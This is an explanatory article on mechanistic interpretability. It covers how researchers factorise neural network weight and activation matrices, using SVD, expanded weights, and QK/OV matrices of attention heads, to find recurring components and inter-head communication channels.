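# Factorising neural network weights and activations to find recurring components

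## What factorising a network's matrices can reveal

Matrix factorisation means writing a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, as a product of smaller or simpler matrices or, equivalently, as a sum of simple parts. Trained neural networks store what they have learned in matrices, but a single entry rarely means much. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, therefore factorise these matrices. They hope that a modest number of parts will account for many entries, and that the same parts will recur across neurons, inputs, layers or networks.

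### Weights, activations and layers

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes in one list of numbers and outputs another. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input, so they change with the input. The weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A neuron is one entry in a layer's output. To compute it, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer's weight matrix has one row for each neuron, containing that neuron's weights.

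A small example is a layer with four inputs and three neurons whose weight matrix W has the rows (1,1,0,0), (0,0,1,1) and (1,1,1,1). The input (1,1,0,0) produces the weighted sums 2, 0 and 2, and the input (0,0,1,1) produces 0, 2 and 2, so neuron 3 responds to both inputs.

Most language models use a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as keeping a running vector, called the residual stream, for every token (a short piece of text). This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding the layer's output vector. Some layers consist of ordinary neurons, which work on one token at a time. The others consist of attention heads, which move information from one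 token's position to another's. In each head, one matrix product, the QK matrix, sets how strongly each position attends to each earlier one, and another, the OV matrix, sets what the head copies across.

### Features, circuits and superposition

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form in different networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Sometimes the direction is a single neuron, as in the image classifier InceptionV1, which has neurons that respond to curves of one particular orientation. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. For example, one neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1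 detects cars, and its incoming weights increase its activation when there are windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* because they did not trust any single one. Their hypothesis about the form of a representation is more exact. If features with directions d₁, d₂, … take the values x₁, x₂, …, then the activation vector is x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …. The values can depend on the input in any non-linear way, but the activation vector is a linear function of the values. Under this hypothesis, a matrix whose rows are the activation vectors for many inputs equals a matrix of feature values times a matrix of feature directions, which is a factorisation.

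Individual neurons often don't correspond to single features. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. They point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. They also noticed that although one layer has a neuron dedicated to detecting cars, the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

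They called this superposition, a term that later came to mean, more precisely, representing more features than a layer has dimensions, along directions that overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues produced it deliberately by training small networks to compress 20 synthetic features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when the features were always active, but when most features were zero most of the time, it stored extra ones, at first by giving two features exactly opposite directions. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature also produces a weak signal for features with overlapping directions. Interference stays low when features are sparse because they are rarely active together.

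A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two because the superposition hypothesis requires features to be directions and to outnumber the dimensions. Neuron 3 of W is polysemantic without superposition, because it responds to two unrelated patterns in a layer that has three neurons and only two patterns to represent. A factorisation method can work well on a layer like W and still fail when features outnumber dimensions. A matrix with five columns has rank at most five, so a method that returns no more parts than the matrix has dimensions cannot give each of 20 features its own part.

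### A sum of rank-one parts

The simplest part that a matrix can have is a rank-one matrix, the product uvᵀ of a column u and a row vᵀ. Applied to an input x, it gives (v·x)u. In words: measure how much of v the input contains, then output that multiple of u. So v is the direction the part reads and u is the direction it writes. A factorisation of a weight matrix into r such parts is

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uᵣvᵣᵀ,

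or W = UVᵀ for short, with the write directions as the columns of U and the read directions as the columns of V. Each term is a weight component.

The example matrix needs two components. Let a = (1,1,0,0) and b = (0,0,1,1). Neuron 1 uses a, neuron 2 uses b, and neuron 3 uses both, so the component that reads a writes to (1,0,1) and the component that reads b writes to (0,1,1). The factorisation doesn't save storage here, because W has 12 entries and the four vectors have 14 in total. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with ten components, the count would fall from a million to 20,000. But the factorisation does help explain the example matrix, by showing that neuron 3 contains no new pattern and that neurons 1 and 3 share the component a.

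### Many factorisations, one matrix

Unfortunately a and b are not the only pair that works. Their sum, a+b = (1,1,1,1), and their difference, a−b = (1,1,−1,−1), rebuild W just as exactly:

| Neuron | Weights | From a and b | From a+b and a−b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1,0,0) | a | ½(a+b) + ½(a−b) |
| 2 | (0,0,1,1) | b | ½(a+b) − ½(a−b) |
| 3 | (1,1,1,1) | a + b | (a+b) |

Neurons 1 and 2 share no components when the weights are factorised into a and b, but they share both components and differ only in a sign when the weights are factorised into a+b and a−b. The layer computes the same output for every possible input in either case, so comparing outputs cannot show which factorisation is right.

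The general reason takes one line of algebra. For any invertible matrix L,

UVᵀ = (UL)(L⁻¹Vᵀ),

and UL and L⁻¹Vᵀ are a new pair of factors with the same product. In the example, L is the 2×2 matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½). *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) calls this the rotation problem, and it affects almost everything: according to *Matrix Factorizations Based on Induced Norms* (2015), a decomposition is unique up to scale only if the matrix has rank one. The freedom also grows fast. L has r² entries, of which r merely rescale the components, and that leaves r² − r numbers to choose at will. W leaves two. An attention head that works in 64 dimensions, a common size, leaves 4,032.

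A method must therefore add its own requirements. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) defines a factorisation model as the equation W = UVᵀ, a set of permitted matrices for each factor, and a quantity to minimise. The added requirements can go into the permitted sets or the quantity. The model is identifiable for a given matrix if any two solutions differ only in the order and scale of their components. Identifiability depends on the permitted sets, the quantity and the matrix.

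Orthogonality is one such demand. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, requires the read directions to be perpendicular and of length one, and the write directions to be perpendicular and sorted by length. Singular value decomposition then gives a solution that is unique except for signs, unless two components have exactly the same strength, in which case they can still be rotated into each other. *Sparse and Orthogonal Low-rank Collective Matrix Factorization (solrCMF)* (2024) discusses this problem as subspace rotation.

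Requiring orthogonality on both sides splits W into a+b and a−b, because the write directions that go with a and b, (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), are not perpendicular. Forbidding negative numbers gives a and b instead. Requiring every neuron to use a single component gives three components, a, b and a+b. Anyone who knows that W was built from two patterns will feel that a and b are the right answer, but that knowledge comes from outside the matrix, and nobody has it for a trained network. Components always depend on both the weights and the constraint, so a researcher who wants to call a component part of the network's mechanism has to argue that the constraint suits the way the network computes.

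Components that recur across matrices can help constrain the factorisation. The solrCMF method factorises several data matrices at once and lets them share factors, and its paper notes that adding matrices can help determine rotations that a single matrix leaves undetermined. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* explains that arrays with three indices, such as a stack of matrices, usually have unique decompositions under much milder conditions than a single matrix does.

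### Two meanings of "motif"

People who look for recurring structure in networks often use the word "motif" for two different things, and a network could have many of one without the other. The first is a shared component, which is a direction or rank-one matrix that the network uses in more than one place, like *a* in neurons 1 and 3. The second is a wiring motif, which is a small pattern of connections that occurs more often than expected by chance, whatever the connected units represent.

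The wiring sense of "motif" comes from biology. Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, took a word already widely used for recurring stretches in sequences and applied it to diagrams of which gene regulates which. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs*, extended the idea to food webs, electronic circuits, the World Wide Web and the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. They define a motif as a pattern that appears significantly more often than in randomised networks where every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections. Their best-known example is the feed-forward loop, in which X acts on Y and both X and Y act on Z. Milo and colleagues counted 40 of these loops in the gene network of *E. coli*, against 7 ± 3 in the randomised versions. Among the worm's neurons they counted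 125 against 90 ± 10, a much smaller excess in proportion. In food webs the loop was rarer than expected by chance.

The first part of Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* (2020) is about such motifs. The Circuits thread in Distill, an online machine learning journal, opened with *Zoom In* in 2020 and borrowed the term for artificial networks, citing an earlier printing of Alon's book. Olah and colleagues define a circuit motif as a recurring, abstract pattern in circuits. Their examples include superposition and "unioning over cases", where a network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then combines them into a detector that responds to either.

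The Distill motifs are patterns that experienced observers kept seeing. Unlike the motifs in biology, they were not counted or compared with a randomised network. Relying on observation is a reasonable way to start a field, but it supports a much weaker claim than finding a pattern 40 times in a real network and 7 times in randomised ones.

### The same circuit, rotated

The Distill group documented equivariance more thoroughly than any other motif. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes families of neurons in InceptionV1 that are rotated, enlarged, mirrored or hue-shifted copies of one another. One family consists of ten curve detectors that together cover the full circle of orientations. Rotating the image by about 36 degrees moves the activity from each detector to its neighbour. In symbols, f(g·x) = g·f(x), where f maps an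 image patch to the ten activations, and g rotates the patch on the left-hand side and reorders the activations on the right.

The weights have the same symmetry. Curve detectors in one layer receive input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Each is excited by the earlier detector of its own orientation and inhibited by the one facing the opposite way, and the small grid of weights connecting them rotates with the curve. If T moves every detector one step round the circle, the rule is that the weight from p to q equals the weight from T(p) to T(q). If this rule held exactly, the 100 connections between ten earlier and ten later detectors would include only ten different ones, up to rotation. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding one function pasted repeatedly into a computer program, which a reader has to understand only once.

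W is a small example of the same thing. Shifting an input by two places, with the ends joined, turns a into b. Neurons 1 and 2 then swap outputs while neuron 3's output stays the same, so neurons 1 and 2 are copies of one template and neuron 3 is a union over the two cases. A factorisation into a and b does not reveal this, because the two vectors are perpendicular and so look unrelated by any ordinary measure of similarity. The pair a+b and a−b fits the symmetry better, since the shift leaves a+b unchanged and only reverses the sign of a−b. To recognise a family of copies, one has to compare components while allowing for a transformation, and guess which transformation to allow.

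The evidence that the families are real is strong for the curve detectors. When the researchers rotated images that activated one detector, the others responded in turn. They also trained a second network in which half the neurons were forced to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly, but it developed counterparts of the curve, boundary and fur detectors that InceptionV1 had formed without this constraint. The design guaranteed the rotated copies but not what they would detect, so this counts as a successful prediction. However, Olah and colleagues found the families by inspecting neurons by hand, chose some of their examples because the weights were clean, and warn that the copies are only approximate. One member of a family may have a small exception in its wiring that the template doesn't show.

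### Where a component might recur

"The same part turns up again" can mean at least five things, and each calls for its own comparison.

- Across neurons. Several rows of one weight matrix use the same read direction, or the same template after a rotation or a shift. The weights alone can show this, subject to the choice of constraint.
- Across inputs. The network needs the same component on many different inputs. Weights are identical on every input, so here a researcher has to look at activations as well.
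- Across tasks. One component serves jobs that an observer would describe differently. That it is active in both is suggestive, but the test is whether removing it damages both.
- Across layers and heads. In a transformer all layers read from and write to one residual stream, which makes it possible to compare their directions directly. InceptionV1 has no such common space. There the claim that small curves build small circles in an early layer, and large curves build large circles in a later one, rests on what the neurons respond to and on the look of the weights.
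- Across separately trained networks. This is the hardest case, because two networks have no coordinates in common. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models could therefore compute exactly the same thing while their raw directions looked unrelated.

*Zoom In* reports curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors (which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse on the other) in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. Olah and colleagues describe this as anecdotal evidence that features recur across networks. They add that correlated activity would not show that two neurons detect the same feature, since a detector of fur and a detector of dog bodies respond to many of the same pictures. To establish that a circuit recurs, they would want to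 match features over several layers in several models and then find the same structure in the weights connecting those features.

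## Choosing which matrix to factorise

A researcher can factorise a matrix of weights, a matrix of activations, or a matrix that combines the two. Each leaves out different information, so the same factorisation method can find different components in the same network.

### Activations and single weight matrices

An activation matrix has one row per input (or per token) and one column per neuron or residual-stream dimension. Factorising it shows which directions vary together over the chosen inputs, but not whether any later layer uses those directions. Suppose the activations vary mostly along a direction d, and every later weight matrix returns zero when applied to d. Most factorisations would rank d first, although removing it would change nothing. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) suspect that ignoring the weights explains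 some of the known faults of sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from activations alone. The result also depends on scale. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that stretching the activation space changes the squared error that such methods minimise, and so can change which dictionary they select.

A single weight matrix contains every connection between two adjacent layers and requires no data, but it doesn't show which inputs occur in practice. For image networks, we also have to choose how to lay out the matrix. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so its weights form an array with four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel (a channel is one detector applied everywhere). We have to merge these into two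 indices to get a matrix. If each row is one output channel at one offset, a component is a group of input channels that can recur at several offsets. If each row is a whole output channel, a component also has a fixed spatial layout, so the same group of inputs moved one pixel to the left counts as a different component.

### Expanded weights

The connection that matters often spans several weight matrices. InceptionV1, for example, has bottleneck layers, which compress many channels into a few so that the next large convolution needs less computation. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) note that these narrow layers are often polysemantic because so much information passes through them. They skip such layers by using expanded weights, the product of successive weight matrices.

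The matrix W from the previous section shows why this helps. Suppose a network computed W in two steps, through a narrow layer whose two neurons have the weights a+b and a−b. The first neuron responds to both patterns, and the second responds positively to a and negatively to b. The three output neurons then combine them with the weights (½, ½), (½, −½) and (1, 0). Multiplying the two matrices gives W again, with rows a, b and a+b and without the mixed neurons.

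Voss and colleagues compute expanded weights with gradients. In a linear network y = W₂W₁x, the derivative of output yₖ with respect to input xᵢ is the entry of W₂W₁ in row k and column i. The software that trains networks already calculates such derivatives, so one backward pass from yₖ returns all of row k, and the researcher doesn't need to know how the program stores its weights. A ReLU has a slope of 0 for some inputs and 1 for others, so it makes the gradient depend on the input. Voss and colleagues remove this dependence by ignoring the non-linear steps or replacing each with the closest linear one.

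Using expanded weights reduces accuracy. If the narrow layer in the example had ReLUs, the input (0,0,1,1) would send −2 to the second narrow neuron, the ReLU would replace it with 0, and output neuron 2 would receive 1 instead of the 2 calculated from the expanded weights.

The method can still reveal a simple pattern behind a complicated one. One InceptionV1 neuron gets its strongest inputs from several detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour. Expanding its weights one layer further back shows that these connections together detect an absence of colour in the centre of the patch.

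The residual stream is a bottleneck throughout a transformer. A layer of ordinary neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by 100 to 1. They therefore multiply one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights, and call the product virtual weights. The product is exact apart from normalisation, because the stream only adds up the layers' outputs. But it describes only the direct route between the two layers, and extending it through a layer of neurons would again mean ignoring a non-linear step.

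### When the two effects cancel

Boundary detectors in InceptionV1 combine high-low frequency detectors of both orientations, so they respond to an edge between fine and coarse texture whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture on the left excites one kind of high-low frequency detector and inhibits the other, and fine texture on the right does the reverse. These effects cancelled when Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights out. A neuron two layers back strongly influenced the high-low frequency detectors, but its expanded weights to the boundary detector suggested almost no influence.

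A network with one input is enough to reproduce the failure. Let x be the amount of fine texture on the left minus the amount on the right, and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

The expanded weight from x to y is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, even though y rises whenever the two sides differ. So a zero in a matrix of expanded weights can mean either that two neurons are unrelated or that one strongly affects the other, but in opposite directions on different inputs.

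Per-example gradients separate these cases. With the ReLUs left in place, the gradient is +1 at every positive x and −1 at every negative x. The matrix to factorise has one row per example, because averaging the rows could bring the cancellation back. Voss and colleagues propose factorising such gradients to find the main cases, and some later methods for learning weight components use this idea. Gradients can miss what a model depends on, because they measure the effect of a very small change. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an attention head that already attends almost entirely to one token. Small changes to that token's key barely alter the attention, so the gradient is close to zero even though the head depends on that token.

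### The two products in an attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices. Three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn a residual-stream vector into a much shorter query, key and value. The fourth, W_O, turns a short vector back into a stream-sized one. If xᵢ is the stream at position i, the head scores each position j by multiplying the query from i with the key from j:

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ.

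The softmax function turns the scores for position i, usually after division by a constant, into positive attention weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights and applies W_O:

hᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(W_O W_V)xⱼ.

The right-hand sides use the QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, and the OV matrix, W_O W_V, instead of separate queries, keys and values. In most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which have 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, both matrices are 768 by 768 with a rank of at most 64.

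A component uvᵀ of the OV matrix reads v and writes u, as before. A component of the QK matrix adds (u·xᵢ)(v·xⱼ) to the score, so it has two read directions, one for the attending position i and one for the position j it might attend to. The QK matrix therefore shows only which pairs of properties attract attention, and the OV matrix shows only what the head then copies. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) notes that adding the same amount to every score for position i leaves the attention unchanged. A QK component therefore has no effect, however large it is, if its v has the same dot product with every token.

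Neither matrix requires data. For example, *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) factorises OV matrices in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, without showing it any images. Elhage and colleagues also multiplied the matrices by the model's token tables to relate the directions to words. The result has one entry for every pair of tokens, which is 2.5 billion entries per head for about 50,000 tokens, so it still needs factorising.

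### Why only the products count

As with the factors U and V in the previous section, replacing W_K with MW_K and W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_Q leaves the QK matrix unchanged for any invertible matrix M of the head's size. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states the same rule for the OV matrix, where W_V becomes MW_V and W_O becomes W_O M⁻¹. If M multiplies one key coordinate by 100 and leaves the rest alone, factorising W_K by itself will probably rank that coordinate first, even though the head's output is unchanged.

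The same problem affects activations recorded inside the head. Yao and colleagues conclude that lengths and angles among queries or keys are properties of a particular parameter setting rather than the model, whereas M has no effect on the residual stream. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) computes the covariance between queries and keys when a chosen property matches, subtracts the covariance when it doesn't, and factorises the difference. Changing M changes the individual singular vectors of this difference but not its rank.

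### Rotary position encoding and normalisation

Most modern language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. The rotation acts on pairs of coordinates, each pair turning at its own speed. Writing Rᵢ for the rotation at position i, *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) derives the score as

sᵢⱼ = (RᵢW_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(RⱼW_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀRᵢᵀRⱼW_K)xⱼ.

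RᵢᵀRⱼ depends only on the distance between i and j, so the head has a separate QK matrix for each distance. The OV matrix does not change with distance.

This also removes most of the freedom in M, which must now leave all of those matrices unchanged. Bento shows that M can only rotate and rescale within each coordinate pair. In a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64. Because M can still rescale, Yao and colleagues' warning about lengths and angles still applies.

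The simplest option is to factorise the matrix for distance zero, which is W_QᵀW_K again. *SVD-Attention* (2026), which discusses this for the language model Llama-2-7B, treats it as a practical approximation to the full interaction. Its accuracy should depend on the head. Bento measures how much the QK matrix changes at distances 1, 2, 4 and so on, relative to its size at distance zero. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the change tended to be small in induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The rank correlation between the change and a head's induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. The distance-zero matrix is therefore probably a more accurate summary of induction heads than of heads that attend by position, although Bento's measure weights every direction in the stream equally, including any that the model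 never uses on real text.

In a study they call preliminary, Franco and colleagues also trained a very small model with rotary encoding. The singular vectors of its distance-zero matrix still lined up with the features the head had to match, even for a pair of features whose target score varied with distance. Keeping each coordinate pair whole or factorising the matrices for many distances together would be more faithful, and *SVD-Attention* suggests both.

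Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's average, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned multiplier and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the division into the weights that follow. The divisor differs for each token, but dividing by it doesn't change the vector's direction. Researchers should factorise the folded matrix, because the learned multipliers stretch some coordinates more than others and so change the components. They should also be careful when comparing the strength of paths that pass through different normalisation steps, because each path has its own variable scale.

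### Weighting by data

The largest component of a weight matrix may read a direction in which the inputs hardly vary. *BALF* (2025), a paper on compressing networks, makes the point that an error in the weights distorts the output much more when it lies along an input direction with large activations. The remedy is to measure error in the layer's output. Let Ŵ be an approximation to W, let D = W − Ŵ be the error, and let C be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs, which is their covariance matrix if their mean is zero. Then

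average of ‖Dx‖² = ‖DS‖²,

where S is the square root of C (so SS = C) and ‖DS‖² is the sum of the squared entries of DS. The best approximation with r components therefore comes from factorising WS instead of W, keeping the r largest components, and multiplying by S⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates. *LatentLLM* (2025) compares this with other weightings from the compression literature and finds that the square root is the optimal one.

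Suppose W = diag(10, 1) and the two inputs are uncorrelated, with means of zero and standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. Then S = diag(0.1, 10) and WS = diag(1, 10), so the order of importance reverses. If only one component can be kept, choosing the largest in W keeps the first and gives an average squared output error of 100, while choosing the largest in WS keeps the second and gives an error of 1.

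Both sides of a QK matrix need weighting, because both read from the residual stream. Franco and colleagues found evidence that a component's singular value is a poor guide to its importance in these matrices. They decomposed the attention of several heads in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a prompt whose correct completion is a person's name. The components that contributed most to the attention often had some of the smallest singular values.

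They also proved that when a simplified head learns to respond to one pair of features, its read directions are the feature directions multiplied by the inverse of a covariance matrix of the features. This tilts the read directions away from other features that would interfere. So even a correct weight component shows the direction that a head reads, which may differ from the direction in which the model represents the feature. Multiplying by the covariance matrix undoes the tilt, and in their toy model this brought the vectors closer to the true features.

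Weighting has a drawback when the goal is to explain a network rather than shrink it. A direction that matters on only one input in 10,000 adds almost nothing to C, so the weighted factorisation may discard the component that responds to it. The method also treats all errors in a layer's output as equally harmful, regardless of how later layers use that output. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) therefore ranks the weighted components by their estimated effect on the whole model's loss.

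| Question | Matrix to factorise |
|---|---|
| Which directions vary together on these inputs? | Activations, one row per input |
| Which input patterns do the neurons in a layer share? | The layer's weight matrix W |
| Which parts of W affect the output most on typical inputs? | W times the square root of the input covariance |
| How does one layer affect another across a narrow layer? | Expanded weights |
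| Does a neuron respond to the same input in opposite ways? | Gradients, one row per example |
| What makes a head attend to a token? | The QK matrix, one per distance if the encoding is rotary |
| What does a head copy once it attends? | The OV matrix |

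## Singular value and eigenvalue decomposition

The usual first method to try on a chosen matrix is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It exists for every matrix and requires no training. It writes a matrix of rank r as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

The read directions v₁, v₂, … are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the write directions u₁, u₂, …. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are positive numbers that give the strength of each component, ordered from largest to smallest. Of all inputs of length one, v₁ produces the longest output, which has length σ₁ and points along u₁. Of those perpendicular to v₁, v₂ produces the longest output, and so on. The sum of the first k components is the rank-k matrix closest to the original in squared error.

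Most papers call the u's left singular vectors and the v's right singular vectors. Papers that write activations as rows, such as *From Weights to Concepts*, swap the roles, so a head reads along the left singular vector and writes along the right one.

### What SVD finds in the example matrix

The read directions are the eigenvectors of WᵀW. An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix rescales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For the example matrix, whose rows are a, b and a+b,

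WᵀW(a+b) = 6(a+b) and WᵀW(a−b) = 2(a−b).

The singular values are the square roots of these eigenvalues:

| Singular value | Read direction | Write direction |
|---|---|---|
| √6 ≈ 2.45 | (1,1,1,1)/2 | (1,1,2)/√6 |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | (1,1,−1,−1)/2 | (1,−1,0)/√2 |

SVD therefore recovers a+b and a−b rather than the patterns a and b. It requires write directions to be perpendicular, which already rules out a and b. It also orders directions by strength, starting with the strongest, and when some neurons respond to two patterns, a mixture of the patterns is stronger than either one. Scaled to length one, a and b each produce an output of length 2, while the blend (1,1,1,1)/2 produces an output of length 2.45 because neuron 3 responds to both halves of it.

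Dropping the weaker component removes the difference between the two patterns. The first component accounts for three quarters of the sum of W's squared entries (6 of 8), but it gives neurons 1 and 2 the same weights, (½,½,½,½).

### When singular values are nearly equal

Suppose we delete neuron 3, leaving only the rows a and b. Both singular values are now √2, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane of a and b are equally valid singular vectors. A tiny change to the weights then determines which pair SVD returns. If we increase neuron 1's weights by 1%, SVD returns a and b. If we instead restore neuron 3 with its weights scaled to a tenth, SVD returns a+b and a−b. The singular values are about 1.428 and 1.414 in both cases, so we can't use them to tell the two cases apart.

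Such changes barely affect the plane itself. When several singular values lie close together, it is therefore safer to interpret the space their vectors span than the individual vectors.

### Reading singular vectors as lists of words

SVD was already an established tool for studying simple networks. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that in deep networks with no non-linear steps, it almost fully describes how they learn hierarchies of concepts. In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, of the AI company Conjecture, applied it to language model weights, mainly those of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 attention layers and 24 layers of neurons. They decomposed the OV matrices and the input and output matrices of the neuron layers. Each of these matrices has singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. They multiplied each of these vectors by the table the model uses to turn its final residual-stream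 vector into a score for every token, then listed the tokens with the highest scores. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves a component unchanged, so they also read the list for the opposite direction. In one late attention head, one direction had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other.

Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 for each neuron layer's input matrix. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They estimated that 70–80% of the leading directions in later layers were interpretable. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of each neuron-layer matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check each label. The share of interpretable directions rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones, but they warned that GPT-3 tended to find themes where there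 were none.

The first direction was usually an exception, because it often yielded only very common tokens. Brown had also found the top direction less interpretable when decomposing the layers of image classifiers. In the classifier VGG-16, it tended to respond to a fur texture shared by many classes. Similarly, the first component of the example matrix is what the two patterns have in common.

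Readers raised several objections. One was the instability described above, although Millidge and Black replied that the singular values they had plotted were reasonably well spaced. Another was that SVD must miss many features if the model uses superposition. A third was that SVD also produces readable topics when applied to a table of which words occur in which documents, with no neural network involved. A readable word list might therefore reflect the statistics of language rather than a step in the model's computation.

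In the control, random matrices produced no readable lists, which rules out chance, but a different set of directions within the same space might have been just as readable. Deleting the fire direction from the weights lowered the probability of "fire" more than deleting other directions did, though deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. This suggests that the directions affect the output, but doesn't show that they are the right units.

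*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) explains features in a way that makes the explanations easier to refute. It takes the top three singular vectors on the query, key, value and output sides of each head and treats the positive and negative directions of each vector as separate features. A language model writes an explanation of each feature from the 16 passages, out of 5 million tokens of text, that activate it most. The explanation is then tested on whether it distinguishes 8 activating passages from 20 random ones.

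### Finding the channel between two attention heads

Singular vectors have been more informative about how attention heads communicate, because researchers can check these results against known behaviour. Much of this work uses the indirect object identification task, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. Duplicate-token heads detect that John has already appeared, and inhibition heads pass this information to mover heads, which then attend less to John and copy Mary.

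Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, asked whether the weights alone reveal these connections. They started from the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which measures how much of what one matrix writes another one reads:

score(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. On whole matrices the score was too noisy to use: heads known to communicate did not reliably score higher than random pairs. So they decomposed W₁ and scored each component separately. For a single component σuvᵀ, the formula reduces to ‖W₂u‖/‖W₂‖. The singular value cancels, so a weak component can score as highly as a strong one if it writes where the later head reads.

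This made the connections visible. In the paper's notation, head 8.6 is head 6 of layer 8, and 8.6.2 is its component 2, counting from zero. This component's score with mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, and duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads through two components.

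To test the channels, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero and measured the mover head's attention to Mary minus its attention to the first John. Removing the highest-scoring component of one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although doing so in head 7.3 had little effect. They also kept only one component in each inhibition head. The average difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the components chosen by composition score, but to 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values, so looking only at the top component of each head would have missed almost all of the mechanism.

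The inhibition channel carries a name's position rather than the name itself. When Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its component's write direction, the sign of the multiple determined whether the mover head avoided the first or the second name, whichever names were in the prompt. They also swapped the channel's contents between pairs of nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and changed the answer to the other name in 35% of cases. Directions that other researchers had trained for this purpose did only moderately better, at 111.5% and 45.1%.

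The same components also matter in another task. The prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied the outputs of three inhibition components together and found that different regions of this three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to different positions in the list. The regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects. With three objects, choosing the region that matched the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. This result is evidence about the mechanism rather than a way to improve the model, since choosing the region requires knowing the answer. It is also good evidence that components recur across tasks, because intervening on the same channel changes behaviour in both.

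However, Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component when they decomposed the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads. They also relied on a circuit that others had already mapped. They found a similar single-component channel in Pythia-160M, but could not calculate scores involving queries and keys because the model uses rotary position encoding.

### Decomposing the attention on one prompt

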